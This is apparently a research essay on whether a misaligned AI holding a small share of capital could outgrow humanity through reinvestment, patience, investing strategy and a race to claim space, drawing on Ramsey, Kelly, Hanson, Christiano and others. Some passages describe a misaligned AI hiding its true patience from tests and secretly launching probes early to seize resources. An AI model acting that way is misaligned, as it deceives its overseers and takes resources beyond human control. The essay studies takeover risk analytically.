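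In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell argued that people whose wants run out have less reason to save than people who always want more. He compared two people who start out equally rich. One soon has enough of everything capital can provide, while the other never does because they want to explore the universe or keep enlarging their own mind. The second person would save more and end up with most of the wealth. Trammell added that preferring a human therapist to an AI one makes little difference if both people tire of machine-made things equally quickly.

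An owner can have a large surplus and still have no reason to invest it. If a woman's capital returns $1 million a year and she can't think of anything to buy after the first $100,000, she has a surplus of $900,000, as the optimists expect. But she won't want anything more later either, so she has no reason to spend the surplus or invest it. If an AI manages her money and reinvests whatever she doesn't ask for, her saved share is 90%. If she gives the surplus to her nephews, the saved share depends on what they do with it. The surplus reliably becomes new machines only if its owner wants something more from it or if it is reinvested by default.

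Some people do seem to want more than consumption. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but leaves most of his wealth in the company, which is building data centres. Trammell suggested that others might accumulate wealth to gain political or religious influence, or to fill the universe with monuments to themselves. Imas, the other economist in the interview, thought that wealth is usually a way to win admiration, and that people with enough wealth and admiration eventually buy things or build libraries, but Patel replied that they build libraries because they are going to die.

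Trammell thought that there have always been people determined to accumulate wealth, but that their fortunes have not lasted because heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away. If he is right, the past is weaker evidence of what rich people want than of how hard it has been to keep a fortune together after its founder's death. Longer lives or AI managers could make this easier, and then a few unusually patient owners might matter more than the average person.

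### Paying other people

People who were tired of machine-made goods could still spend their surplus in what Imas calls the "relational sector", which consists of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. He described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they heard that there would be 500 copies, they bid much less for the human print but about the same for the AI print. Imas takes this to mean that buyers wanted a connection with the artist. The experiment only tested art prints, and he said economists don't have the data to estimate how large this kind of demand would be.

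Under full automation, spending of this kind does little to slow the human side's growth. When a listener pays a pianist $1,000, the money changes hands, but together they own as many machines as before. The concert uses some electricity and adds wear to the piano. Growth slows further only if the pianist spends the fee on things that machines have to make. Today, a concert also slows growth by taking up time the pianist could have spent building machines, but full automation removes this effect.

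This also means official saving rates could become very misleading. Suppose machines return 100 units of output in a year, and people consume 10 of them as machine-made goods and pay each other the equivalent of 900 for services. Their total income is 1,000, with 100 from returns and 900 from wages. They spend 910, so statisticians would report a saving rate of 9%, not very different from today's rates. But 90 of the 100 units the machines produced are still available to build more machines, so the saving rate that matters for the contest is 90%.

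Patel pointed out that money would leave an economy of humans serving humans, because people will spend part of their wages on automated goods, while an economy of machines might never buy anything from humans. Paying for services also moves wealth from rich owners, who save a good deal, to performers and carers, who may save less. If people buy their entertainment from a company that a misaligned AI controls, the money leaves the human side altogether.

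Demand for services performed by humans also weakens the motive to save. Trammell imagined a robot that can turn into a hundred robots by next year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. If ballet is all that people still want, saving robots can't get them more of it and can only bid up the price. But a person who is richer than the neighbours can still secure a seat, so competition for seats might keep people saving even when humanity as a whole gains nothing from it.

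### What would a misaligned AI want to consume?

The analysis so far assumes that the misaligned AI consumes nothing. This may bias the comparison against humans or against the AI, depending on the AI's goals.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and doesn't mind when it gets them, should make none until building more machines no longer increases the number it can eventually make. Until then, its saved share is 100%. At a 30% return, one machine can grow into about 3.3 million machines in fifty years, so making paperclips now would greatly reduce the final total. The AI would start early only if the yearly risk of losing its factories came close to the return, and only if it expected people to leave the finished paperclips alone. A 5% chance each year that humans would seize the factories wouldn't be enough, because the factories would be growing by 30%.

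An AI that valued growth for its own sake would never have a reason to stop growing. Patel's example was a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to a new solar system, uses the material there to build copies of itself, and sends them on. Copying itself both satisfies the probe's values and expands its capital, so for this comparison it consumes nothing. Carlsmith describes much the same rival as having "locust-like" values. Trammell remarked that if the probe counts as a person who owns itself, it is always choosing between building another probe and spending resources on something like a ballerina, which it doesn't value very much.

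A misaligned AI could also want immediate results. Training might produce an AI that cares only about getting a high score on its current task, or about keeping its current user in the conversation. If it wanted as much as possible of something in the next hour and cared about nothing afterwards, it would use up whatever it controlled and soon have no resources left. It could do a lot of damage in that hour, but it would not outgrow its competitors over time.

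A less impatient AI would behave more like a human household. Suppose its discount rate is 10% and its θ is 1, so that doubling its consumption halves the value of an extra unit. With a 30% return, by the Euler equation, its capital grows by 20% a year, so it reinvests two thirds of its returns. Humans who reinvested 90% would grow their capital by 27% a year and pull further ahead of it.

Some present wants take very few resources to satisfy. An AI with the goal of keeping one number in one computer's memory at its maximum would need hardly any. It would then be in the same position as the woman with the $900,000 surplus, except that it would have an obvious further aim, making sure nobody ever changes the number. Protecting the number for a very long time could be a reason to acquire almost anything. So an AI with tiny needs is not necessarily harmless, and consuming so little could let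 it grow its resources faster than people do.

It is hard to say which of these aims is most likely. Among many misaligned AIs, the ones that reinvested most would come to hold most of the capital, as with human savers. A single misaligned AI would face no such selection, so people would have to find out its particular aims.

### Could a test reveal an AI's patience?

Economists estimate people's discount rates by offering them choices such as $100 today or $150 in a year, and varying the amounts and delays. The same could be done with a language model, but the result would be hard to interpret. The model learned from human writing, so it might answer as a typical person or a sensible financial adviser would. It also usually has no bank account, and it isn't clear what it would do with $100 on either date.

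A simulated economy would be more informative, because the model would have to keep choosing between spending and investing as the consequences built up. Chassang's farms come fairly close, but they acted on written instructions, so a farm that invested heavily may only have been following them. Any agent that manages money for a client would raise the same difficulty, because a good agent should be as patient as its client, whatever it would choose for itself.

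A misaligned AI may also have reasons to hide what it wants. An AI planning to accumulate for fifty years could give ordinary answers when asked to choose between $100 today and more money later. Measured patience would therefore be weaker evidence about the misaligned AIs in this contest than about systems that have no reason to mislead anyone.

### Who carries the heavier burden?

The table combines the human saving rates with three possible rivals. As before, humans start with 99% of all capital and both sides earn 30%. Each entry is the number of years until the AI owns as much as humans do.

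| What people do with their returns | The AI reinvests everything | The AI reinvests half | The AI reinvests a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 4.1%, like American households in October 2026 | 16 | 33 | 96 |
| Save 14.2%, like euro area households in mid-2026 | 18 | 43 | 264 |
| Save 35%, like the richest 1% of American families | 24 | 102 | Never |
| Spend a tenth and leave the rest in companies | 153 | Never | Never |

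Humans would clearly consume more than an AI that is waiting to make its paperclips, or one that wants growth itself. Such an AI consumes nothing while growth continues, and people will always consume something. How much this slows growth depends on the row of the table. The top rows are probably too pessimistic for a fully automated economy, since they count payments to pianists and nurses as if they used up machines, and they leave out the profits that companies reinvest. I would not rely on the bottom row either. It requires owners to keep shares they could sell, at a time when they have more to spend than anyone has ever had, and the young Norwegian heirs suggest that some of them will sell.

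Human consumption would be the smaller burden on growth only if the misaligned AI wants to consume a great deal soon. This is possible, though easy to forget, because the paperclip story assumes a patience that few people have and that an AI might also lack. But the amount the AI wants to consume would also have to keep growing with its wealth. If it can get what it wants from a fixed amount of resources, it can reinvest nearly all the rest, and human consumption is again the larger burden, as in the first column.

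## Do the most patient end up owning everything?

Some people reinvest almost everything they earn and others reinvest nothing, but the comparison of saving rates treated humans as one saver. Misaligned AIs may also differ in how patient they are. If the thriftiest people gradually come to own most human wealth, the human side will start to save as they do, and its average saving rate today will be a poor guide to how it fares.

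### Ramsey's two classes

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation should save. On the last page, he imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

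This happens because the return on capital falls. Suppose three families have discount rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, the economy still needs workers, and capital returns 8% a year. All three families save because the return exceeds their discount rates. As they buy more machines, each new one adds less to output, and the return drops. Once it is below 6%, the least patient family would rather spend more now and have less later, so it starts selling its machines to the other two, who are still saving. Below 4%, the second family starts selling too. The return settles at 2%, where the most patient family no longer gains by saving more. The other two still prefer to sell at that return, so they continue until they have only their wages.

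Ramsey's own version was a little less extreme, because he assumed that a family with a high enough income has everything it could want, which he called bliss. A family in bliss stops saving, and that leaves some capital for others. For example, suppose a family needs 10 units of income for bliss and 1 to survive. If 100 families share an income of 370, 30 live in bliss and 70 barely survive. Without a ceiling on wants, only families with the lowest discount rate would keep any capital.

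*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) studies households that cannot borrow against their future wages. It proves that if such an economy settles down, the most patient household owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages. That left open whether the economy would settle down, and for three decades models that divided time into separate periods gave different answers. *On Ramseyʼs conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves that it always does when time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's paper, and that the most patient household owns everything after some finite time.

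Economists also use the idea to explain real-world inequality. In *Frank Ramsey’s A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Attanasio describes how Krusell and Smith, 70 years after Ramsey, tried to reproduce the distribution of American wealth using a model with three types of people who differed in patience.

If full automation keeps the return on capital high however many machines there are, as in the AK model, nothing pushes the less patient families to sell. They can get richer every year while their share of total wealth shrinks, and it can shrink slowly. Suppose two equally rich owners have discount rates of 1% and 3%, both value extra consumption in the same way (θ = 2), and capital returns 30% a year. By the Euler equation, their wealth grows by 14.5% and 13.5% a year. The more patient owner needs about 460 years to become 100 times as rich as the other, and a higher return would not shorten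 this.

A third owner with a discount rate of 3% and θ = 1 would outgrow both, with wealth rising by 27% a year. In Ramsey's model growth eventually stops, so θ drops out and only the discount rate matters. When growth continues, an owner who cares less about the future can still save more, because extra wealth loses its value to them more slowly as they get richer. "The most patient" then has to mean the people who reinvest the largest fraction of their returns, whatever their reason.

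If several owners are equally patient, Ramsey's mechanism doesn't favour any of them. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* describes a stock market in which the most patient people end up with all the shares, and any division of the shares among them can last. If a human side and a misaligned AI were equally patient, they could keep a 99 to 1 split of ownership forever.

### Results that escape the conclusion

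The proofs that the most patient end up owning everything assume families that never die out and whose patience never changes. *Heterogeneous Time-Preference and the Distribution of Wealth* instead models an economy in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. Patient people are richer on average, but the most patient never own everything because their heirs may be impatient. This model fits human families better than it fits an AI that can copy its goals exactly.

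*Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models a growing population in which newcomers arrive with no wealth and existing households don't plan for them. The most patient may still end up owning all the capital, as Ramsey predicted, or less patient people may hold some of it too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. Newcomers probably make a difference because they bring labour but no machines. This keeps machines scarce and their return above the lowest discount rate, so somewhat less patient people also find saving worthwhile. Under full automation, newcomers would not make machines scarcer, and they would have no wages to save.

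Self-control also affects who ends up owning wealth. *On impatience, temptation and Ramsey's conjecture* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2017) models people who differ both in how they discount the future and in how strongly present spending tempts them. Resisting temptation lowers their well-being. In this model, more than one group commonly keeps wealth in the long run.

Patience can even be a disadvantage when dealing with others. *Evolution of Impatience* gives an example in which cooperation depends on threats of punishment and evolution favours impatience in one of two groups. Presumably a threat of later punishment has little effect on someone who hardly cares about the future, so others have to offer that person better terms now. A misaligned AI that was hard to deter might gain from its impatience in the same way, although it would save less of what it gained.

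### What risk adds

Unlike Ramsey's families, real investors don't know exactly what their capital will return, and the wealth of two people who save equally can grow at very different speeds if they take different risks. *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (2008) illustrates this with a gamble that an investor can repeat as often as they like. The investor wins an amount equal to the stake with probability 60% and loses the stake otherwise. Someone who stakes everything each time has an expected gain of 20% per round. After 20 rounds, their average wealth across all possible outcomes is 38 times what they began with. But they have nothing left unless they win all 20 rounds, which happens to about one gambler in 27,000.

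The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Logarithms are useful here because wealth multiplies from round to round. If an investor's wealth doubles and then halves, they are back where they started, and the two changes in the logarithm cancel out. In this gamble, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each round. Wealth then typically grows by about 2% a round, far below the 20% the game seems to offer. An investor who stakes 40% slowly loses money, even though every bet is in their favour.

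*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019) recounts Leo Breiman's 1961 proof that a Kelly investor almost surely outperforms anyone with an essentially different strategy, by a factor that grows exponentially. Trammell and Patel apply this result to a fully automated economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and at least some people invest in roughly the Kelly way, the probability that those people own 99% of the world, or any other fraction below 100%, approaches 1 over time.

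The condition that everyone saves equally matters. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied people who choose their own saving rates in an economy that cannot grow without limit. If people can insure against or bet on every possible event, only their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who keeps their wealth, because a cautious investor can make up for lower returns by saving more.

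In standard models, θ describes both saving and attitudes to risk. A misaligned AI that values every paperclip equally has a θ of 0, so it reinvests everything, but it would also stake everything on each round of the gamble and almost certainly go bankrupt. A person with θ = 2 would stake only about 10% and grow their wealth by 1.5% a round, more slowly than a Kelly investor but much more safely. So the AI that saves most could lose everything by gambling, unless it recognised that it can never win more than the whole world and became more careful as it got richer.

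A side that starts with 1% may still have good reason to gamble. CXO Advisory, which reviews research for investors, describes a model in which people care about their share of total wealth. The best strategy in that model can be far from the Kelly rule, depending on the investor's starting share and what the rival does. Trammell and Patel similarly advise anyone who is not yet among the richest to take unusually large risks, because although they will probably go bust, they have no other hope of catching up.

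Taking saving and risk together, they expect the world to belong to those who start out richest, save most, invest in the most Kelly-like way, and are most willing and able to commit to keeping this up. They reject the idea that people with many children will inherit it, because children will no longer bring in wages. Starting rich helps in part because large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small ones. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. A misaligned AI with 1% of the world's capital would easily count as a large investor.

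### Why history looks different

No small group of ancient families owns the world today, which suggests that thrift and careful investing have not been enough so far. *Dreamtime Finance*, by the economist Robin Hanson, points out that large financial markets have existed for at least a century, yet investors who come close to following the Kelly rule are nowhere near dominating them. Hanson thought the main obstacle was that funds can't or won't reinvest most of their gains. He predicted that funds that did would eventually dominate unless the world coordinated to stop them.

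Paul Christiano argues that the most patient have not ended up owning everything because people have been the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation of people. An owner of 1% of the world's capital has received only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income goes to wages. The owner also cannot decide what the next generation will value. Governments may tax or confiscate the fortune, and when the owner dies, it passes to managers with slightly different aims.

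Machine intelligence could change most of this. Someone who owned 1% of all capital would also own about 1% of the machines that do the work. They could choose what those machines value and leave their fortune to an AI manager that shared their aims exactly and never died. Christiano thought that the distribution of wealth might then stay the same for a very long time, which would make Ramsey's immortal families more realistic.

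Occasional spending sprees also slow the growth of a family's fortune, but they matter less when returns are high. Suppose a family reinvests everything, except that once every 30 years an heir spends half the fortune. This lowers its growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year. With a return of 5%, the family loses almost half its growth. With a return of 30%, the effect is the same as consuming 7.7% of returns every year. Trammell and Patel nevertheless think a spree would be more serious after full automation, because the family could no longer rebuild its fortune by working. They also expect shocks such as large wars, which have broken up fortunes in the past, to disappear if AI makes the world more stable.

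Patience may have spread through births. Real interest rates have fallen over millennia, and Stefanski and Trew (2019) argue that this is partly because patient people tend to have more children and pass their patience on. If they are right, selection for patience has been going on all along, but too slowly for any one family to end up owning everything.

### Could better information beat thrift?

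A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay objected that capital will probably end up in the hands of AIs, citing an argument by the blogger Beren. Beren argues that when technology changes quickly, the most valuable kinds of capital are new, and people can't buy a piece of everything because many new companies are hard to find or closed to outsiders. He expects AIs to know more about these investments than their human owners do, so the human share would shrink no matter how much people saved.

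Beren's historical example is the European landowning aristocracy. It entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries as new fortunes came from factories and railways. Doepke and Zilibotti's *Patience Capital and the Demise of the Aristocracy* explains the British case differently. In their model, parents teach their children patience when it will pay off, as it does for a craftsman who trains for years before earning well. Landowners had steady rents and less reason to teach it, so their heirs were badly prepared when industry rewarded patience. Both explanations are worrying for people who live on AI capital, who might misunderstand the new investments and, without careers, would have less reason to raise patient children.

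Blume and Easley's work gives a sense of how much mistakes can slow an investor's growth. Suppose a fair coin decides how an investment turns out each year, and an investor with θ = 1 believes that heads has a 60% chance. If she bets on that belief against someone who knows the coin is fair, her wealth falls behind as fast as if her discount rate were two percentage points higher. Ten such mistakes a year would slow her growth by about 20 percentage points, while consuming 30% of a 30% return would slow it by only nine.

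People lose less money through ignorance when few others live long enough to exploit it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) finds that people with more accurate beliefs often die before they can benefit from them, so prices mostly reflect the views of rich people who were right in the past. An AI that never died could wait until its knowledge became profitable.

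Losing wealth to a rival also does more damage than consuming it. Suppose humans and a misaligned AI both earn 30%, and humans consume nothing but lose a tenth of their returns to the AI every year through bad deals. The AI's wealth equals theirs after 23 years. If humans had consumed that tenth instead, it would have taken 153 years. If humans lose 1% of their returns to the AI, it catches up after 228 years, and they cannot prevent this by saving more, because they already save everything they don't lose.

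Beren's objection is strongest if people invest on their own or cannot trust the AIs that advise them. In the 99-to-1 case, humans have aligned AI that should understand new industries about as well as the misaligned AI does. Trammell and Patel expect investors with equal budgets to get equally good advice from AI. Leaks could still occur if the aligned AI had to wait for its owners to approve every deal, or if the owners overruled it because they preferred to own land.

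### Selection within each side

Suppose that full savers, who reinvest everything, own 5% of human wealth, and everyone else reinvests 35% of their returns, like the richest 1% of American families. Humans as a whole then start out reinvesting a little over 38% of their returns. The table compares this population with one in which everyone reinvests that average share. As before, both sides earn 30%, and the misaligned AI starts with 1% and reinvests everything.

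| Years | Human share if everyone saves the average | Human share with 5% full savers | Full savers' part of human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 27% |
| 25 | 49.1% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 83.2% | 99.9% |

For ten years the two populations hold almost the same share of the world's capital. By year 25 the uniform savers have lost their majority, while the divided population still holds 85%, because full savers own most of its wealth by then. In the long run only the full savers' starting wealth matters. They begin with 4.95% of the world's capital against the AI's 1%, so humans keep about 83%. For humans to keep half, full savers would need to start with just over 1% of human wealth.

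Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, similarly find that when natural resources are private property, a whole economy's long-run growth is determined by the discount rate of its most patient people, not that of the average person.

But to stay ahead of the AI, the thriftiest humans have to reinvest as large a share of their returns as it does. If they held the same 5% of human wealth but reinvested only 95% of their returns, the AI would overtake them after 107 years.

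The misaligned side may go through the same selection. Suppose it consists of many AIs, and full savers hold only 5% of its wealth too. Human full savers then start with 4.95% of the world's capital and AI full savers with 0.05%, so the long-run ratio is again 99 to 1. The outcome therefore depends on whether full savers hold a larger fraction of wealth on one side than on the other. A single misaligned AI that wants growth for its own sake is the hardest case for humans, because a full saver then holds all of the misaligned side's wealth from the start.

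Keeping 83% for humanity in this way would still leave most people with a very small share. After 50 years, the people who reinvested 35% would be about 190 times richer than at the start, but together they would own only about 0.1% of the world's capital. The full savers would own the rest of the human share. Some of them might hold it for everyone's benefit, and others might want monuments to themselves or endless growth. Selection favors people who don't spend, regardless of what they eventually want to do with the money.

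## Does faster growth still matter once resources run out?

Even owners who reinvest everything can't keep growing forever. At 30% a year, they would be ten trillion times richer after a century, and machines on that scale would need a similar increase in matter and energy. Once every available resource is in use, neither side can pull further ahead by building more machines. The gap between them when growth stops is then what matters.

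### The gap at the ceiling

Suppose the misaligned AI reinvests everything, and its wealth has grown G-fold by the time growth stops. Humans who reinvest a fraction s of their returns grow at s times the AI's rate, so their wealth has grown G^s-fold. The ratio of human to AI wealth, initially 99 to 1, is now 99 × G^−(1 − s) to 1. For example, if G is one million and humans reinvest half, the AI becomes a million times richer and humans become a thousand times richer. The ratio falls to about 0.1 to 1, which leaves humans with 9% of the total.

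| What humans reinvest | Human share if G is a million | If G is a billion | If G is ten trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of returns | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| 90% of returns | 96.1% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| 70% of returns | 61.1% | 16.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% of returns | 9.0% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

The return on capital doesn't appear in the formula. At a 30% return the AI takes 46 years to grow a millionfold, and at 60% it takes 23, but humans end up with the same share either way. Humans keep a majority as long as G, the factor by which the AI grows, is below 99^(1/(1 − s)), where s is the fraction they reinvest. That limit is about 9,800 if they reinvest half, 4.5 million if they reinvest 70%, and 10^20 if they reinvest 90%.

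One way to estimate G is from the amount of energy available. *How to make the future better* mentions that someone who captured the solar system's unclaimed resources could have a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People today use about a ten-thousandth of the energy in that sunlight, so total energy use could grow about ten trillion times. The AI's wealth could grow up to 100 times more than the total, because it starts with 1% and could end up with everything. If wealth grows in step with energy use, humans who reinvest 90% would hold about 78% of the solar system when growth stops, and humans who reinvest 70% would hold 0.3%. More efficient machines would raise G further. So people who save nearly everything would still hold most of the wealth when growth stops, but people who save like even the richest households today would have lost almost all of their share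 by then.

Shares can also change after the economy reaches the ceiling. In Ramsey's model, impatient families sell their machines once the return on capital falls. At the ceiling, an AI that was still postponing its paperclips could offer people its whole income for their asteroids, and some would accept.

The formula also assumes that each side grows by reinvesting what it already owns, but most of the solar system has no owner yet. *How to make the future better* warns that one country or company could use a temporary technological lead to take these resources, then outgrow everyone else without military action. A misaligned AI might do the same, and its early claims could matter more than decades of human saving.

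### Hanson's race to the stars

Beyond the solar system, distance limits growth much more than saving does. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After a thousand years, even expansion at the speed of light adds only 0.3% a year to that volume, so competition for resources comes down to who reaches them first.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models such a race. Colonists land at a star in a small ship, or "seed", build an economy there, and then launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so each star goes to the first seed to land. The model ignores the cost of defending a star. The longer colonists stay at a star, the more seeds they can build, but the later those seeds leave.

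Suppose each colony at the frontier launches a million seeds and two of them survive to found new colonies. The number of colonies then doubles every generation. Colonists who left a little earlier might average only 1.5 surviving seeds, but their numbers would still grow, and they would pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants could leave even earlier. The frontier stops speeding up only when an average of one seed per colony survives, because colonists who went any faster would die out. By then the leading colonists are using everything they can to stay in front.

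Colonists who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building something lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and mostly leaves the slow-burning trunks. Slower colonists with other values might later use the resources left behind. If they travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would cover about half as much space.

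This model is bleak for people who want to enjoy some of what they own, because it selects against enjoyment at every stop. But selection requires variety, and Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or mutate, that colonies act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to take over the frontier. Hanson (2008) adds in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

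### Expanding first and enjoying later

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, replied that colonists with other values need not spread much more slowly. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants only to spread. The first can spread at almost full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start creating happy lives.

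Its probes need extra space to store an instruction to do so. A probe already has to carry star maps, engineering knowledge and an AI to run the mission, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might add a billionth to its stored data and slow it by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days.

Selection has limited time to work, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond some billions of light-years are already out of reach. If the competition never ended, even a one-trillionth difference in growth rate would be decisive. Mutation is also far rarer in probes than in living things, because probes can check their instructions against spare copies. Shulman accepted that the happier civilisation would also burn some resources to expand faster. It would stop as the universe filled up, since burning the last stars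 would gain it nothing.

A commenter thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. This greatly reduces how much consumption people have to give up, because a holiday on Earth doesn't slow down probes that have already left.

The launch may need only a small part of the solar system's mass. Sandberg (2018) estimates in *Space races* that, if engineers could convert matter entirely into energy, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. A thousandth of that mass would still be enough to send several tonnes to each star, and people could keep the rest.

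Whether Shulman's answer holds against every rival depends on how much faster or farther a side can expand by burning more resources. Carlsmith imagines colonists with "locust-like" values who burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Colonists who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would not burn it for that gain.

A simple contest illustrates how much a side could lose by refusing. Two sides each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to how much each burns. If both value galaxies for later use, each does best by burning half of what it has, and they split the second galaxy equally. If one side is a locust that burns everything, the other does best by burning about 41% of its own half, which gets it only 29% of the second galaxy.

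Sandberg's calculations suggest that burning more resources soon stops helping. Interstellar gas heats a fast probe, and a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A long, thin probe could go faster, but dust and radiation eventually limit the speed of every design. In Sandberg's scenario, probes also fly directly to distant galaxies, so selection has far fewer generations to act on than in Hanson's, where they make short hops between stars. Sandberg doesn't expect fast settlement to waste a significant part of the universe's resources, unless a side that has reached the speed limit launches huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of success.

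### What a late start costs

Paul Christiano has pointed out that decades of delay are tiny on astronomical timescales. If people spent thirty years enjoying their wealth before launching anything, they would still have billions of years to use whatever they reached.

Faster growth adds very little to the total resources that can be reached. Sandberg puts the edge of the reachable universe at about 15 billion light-years away. A thirty-year delay brings that edge about thirty light-years closer, which reduces the reachable volume by roughly six billionths.

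Humans could lose a very large share of the available resources. If a misaligned AI left the same solar system thirty years before humans did, at the same speed, it would reach every other star thirty years before them. Humans would keep what they already had at home and get almost nothing else.

Late starters could still overtake the AI if they found a way to travel faster. To make up a thirty-year delay over 10,000 light-years, they would need to be about 0.3% faster. Over a billion light-years, they would need to be only about 30 parts in a billion faster. They could therefore reach distant galaxies first even if the AI had already taken the nearby stars, unless its probes were already travelling at the highest speed that any probe can survive.

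Some delays even help. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches immediately for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A group with the other 20% would take 361 years if it also launched immediately. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches a faster probe, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather for at least seven years and at most forty. The larger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars first. Waiting helps here because the smaller group spends the time investing, whereas thirty years of consumption would not have made its probe any faster.

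If both sides can see each other's plans, Sandberg finds that the one with more resources wins outright. It aims a probe of the same mass at every target its rival chooses and uses its extra energy to get there first. This would make the shares at launch much more important than they look in the table. Humans might win nearly everything beyond the solar system if they held 61% of it, and nothing if they held 9%. A weaker side can improve its chances by aiming for only a few targets or launching early in secret. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would have good reason to try both while people were still deciding what they wanted.

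### Is attack harder than defence?

Reaching a star first is worth much less if someone else can take it later. Sandberg assumes that nobody could gain by taking it, because owners who can turn matter into energy could destroy their resources before an invader captured them. The invader would have used up a great deal of its own resources and gained nothing. Sandberg notes that this threat may not deter an attacker whose goal isn't resources.

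Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* says that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give some away, but the final division would depend heavily on who owned what at first. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that strong defences could maintain a balance of power permanently. A human side that had claimed its stars could consume as much of their output as it liked without losing them.

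Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage in space, but he doesn't share their confidence. If they are wrong, peaceful owners would have to keep building weapons to match those of any locusts. No agreement could end that arms race, because locusts would enjoy building the weapons.

Readers debated this in the comments on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. One estimated about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. They argued that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so the first to arrive can protect a system with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker sends far more.

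The same reader raised a serious counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they are huge and unable to dodge. Their owners would have to build something less productive, and would lose much more that way than by making weapons. An attacker might also be able to start a chain reaction such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reader thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could cause it. A side with very few resources could then destroy everyone's, however the stars had been divided.

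These percentages are guesses, and the discussion included no model of a battle. But whether defence or attack is easier determines how long consumption remains a disadvantage. If defence is easier, people have to keep up with a rival only until they have claimed and fortified their share of resources. If attack is easier, they would have to keep matching a rival that could spend its whole income on weapons every year, even long after all resources had been claimed.

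## Does human consumption defeat strategy-stealing?

The strategy-stealing assumption is the main reason to think people can keep up with a misaligned AI, however long they have to. Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The eleventh, "Other preferences", is that people care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. In his example, an AI with 1% of the world's resources uses all of them to influence the future, while humans use only a tenth of their 99% that way. He wouldn't be surprised if the AI then ended up with 10% of the influence.

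In this example, humans have 9.9 units of resources and the AI has 1, so the AI's share is 1/10.9, or 9.2%. Taylor's theorem about copying gives Christiano's rounder figure of one tenth. The humans' 9.9 units are enough for nine groups as large as the AI, with a little left over. If all nine imitate the AI, the ten groups have equal expected shares, so the AI can expect at most a tenth. Humans have given up eight or nine percentage points of the future but still hold about nine tenths of it.

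Christiano meant more than literal spending. Someone who cared only about the distant future might also put up with more misery to stay safe, or expand more ruthlessly.

### Why the advantage might come only once

As the simplest approximation, Christiano suggests considering only people's long-term preferences. Each person can then be treated as two investors, one who wants to consume now and one who wants influence in a thousand years. The short-term investors take nine tenths of human wealth and stop competing with the AI. The long-term investors keep 9.9 units and can copy whatever the AI does. The AI gains from the split but gains nothing further, so Christiano calls this "a one-time advantage" that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. He adds that a majority might even reverse it, for instance by taxing savers.

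The example leaves open whether humans invest a tenth of their wealth or a tenth of their yearly income, and this determines whether the AI gains an advantage only once. If humans set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest all its returns, the ratio stays at 9.9 to 1 for as long as both sides grow. If they reinvest only a tenth of their income each year, the AI catches up after 17 years.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* applies a similar distinction between bounded and unbounded losses to the AI's spending. If people accidentally gave a tenth of their power to an AI that used it all to make paperclips, they would lose only that tenth.

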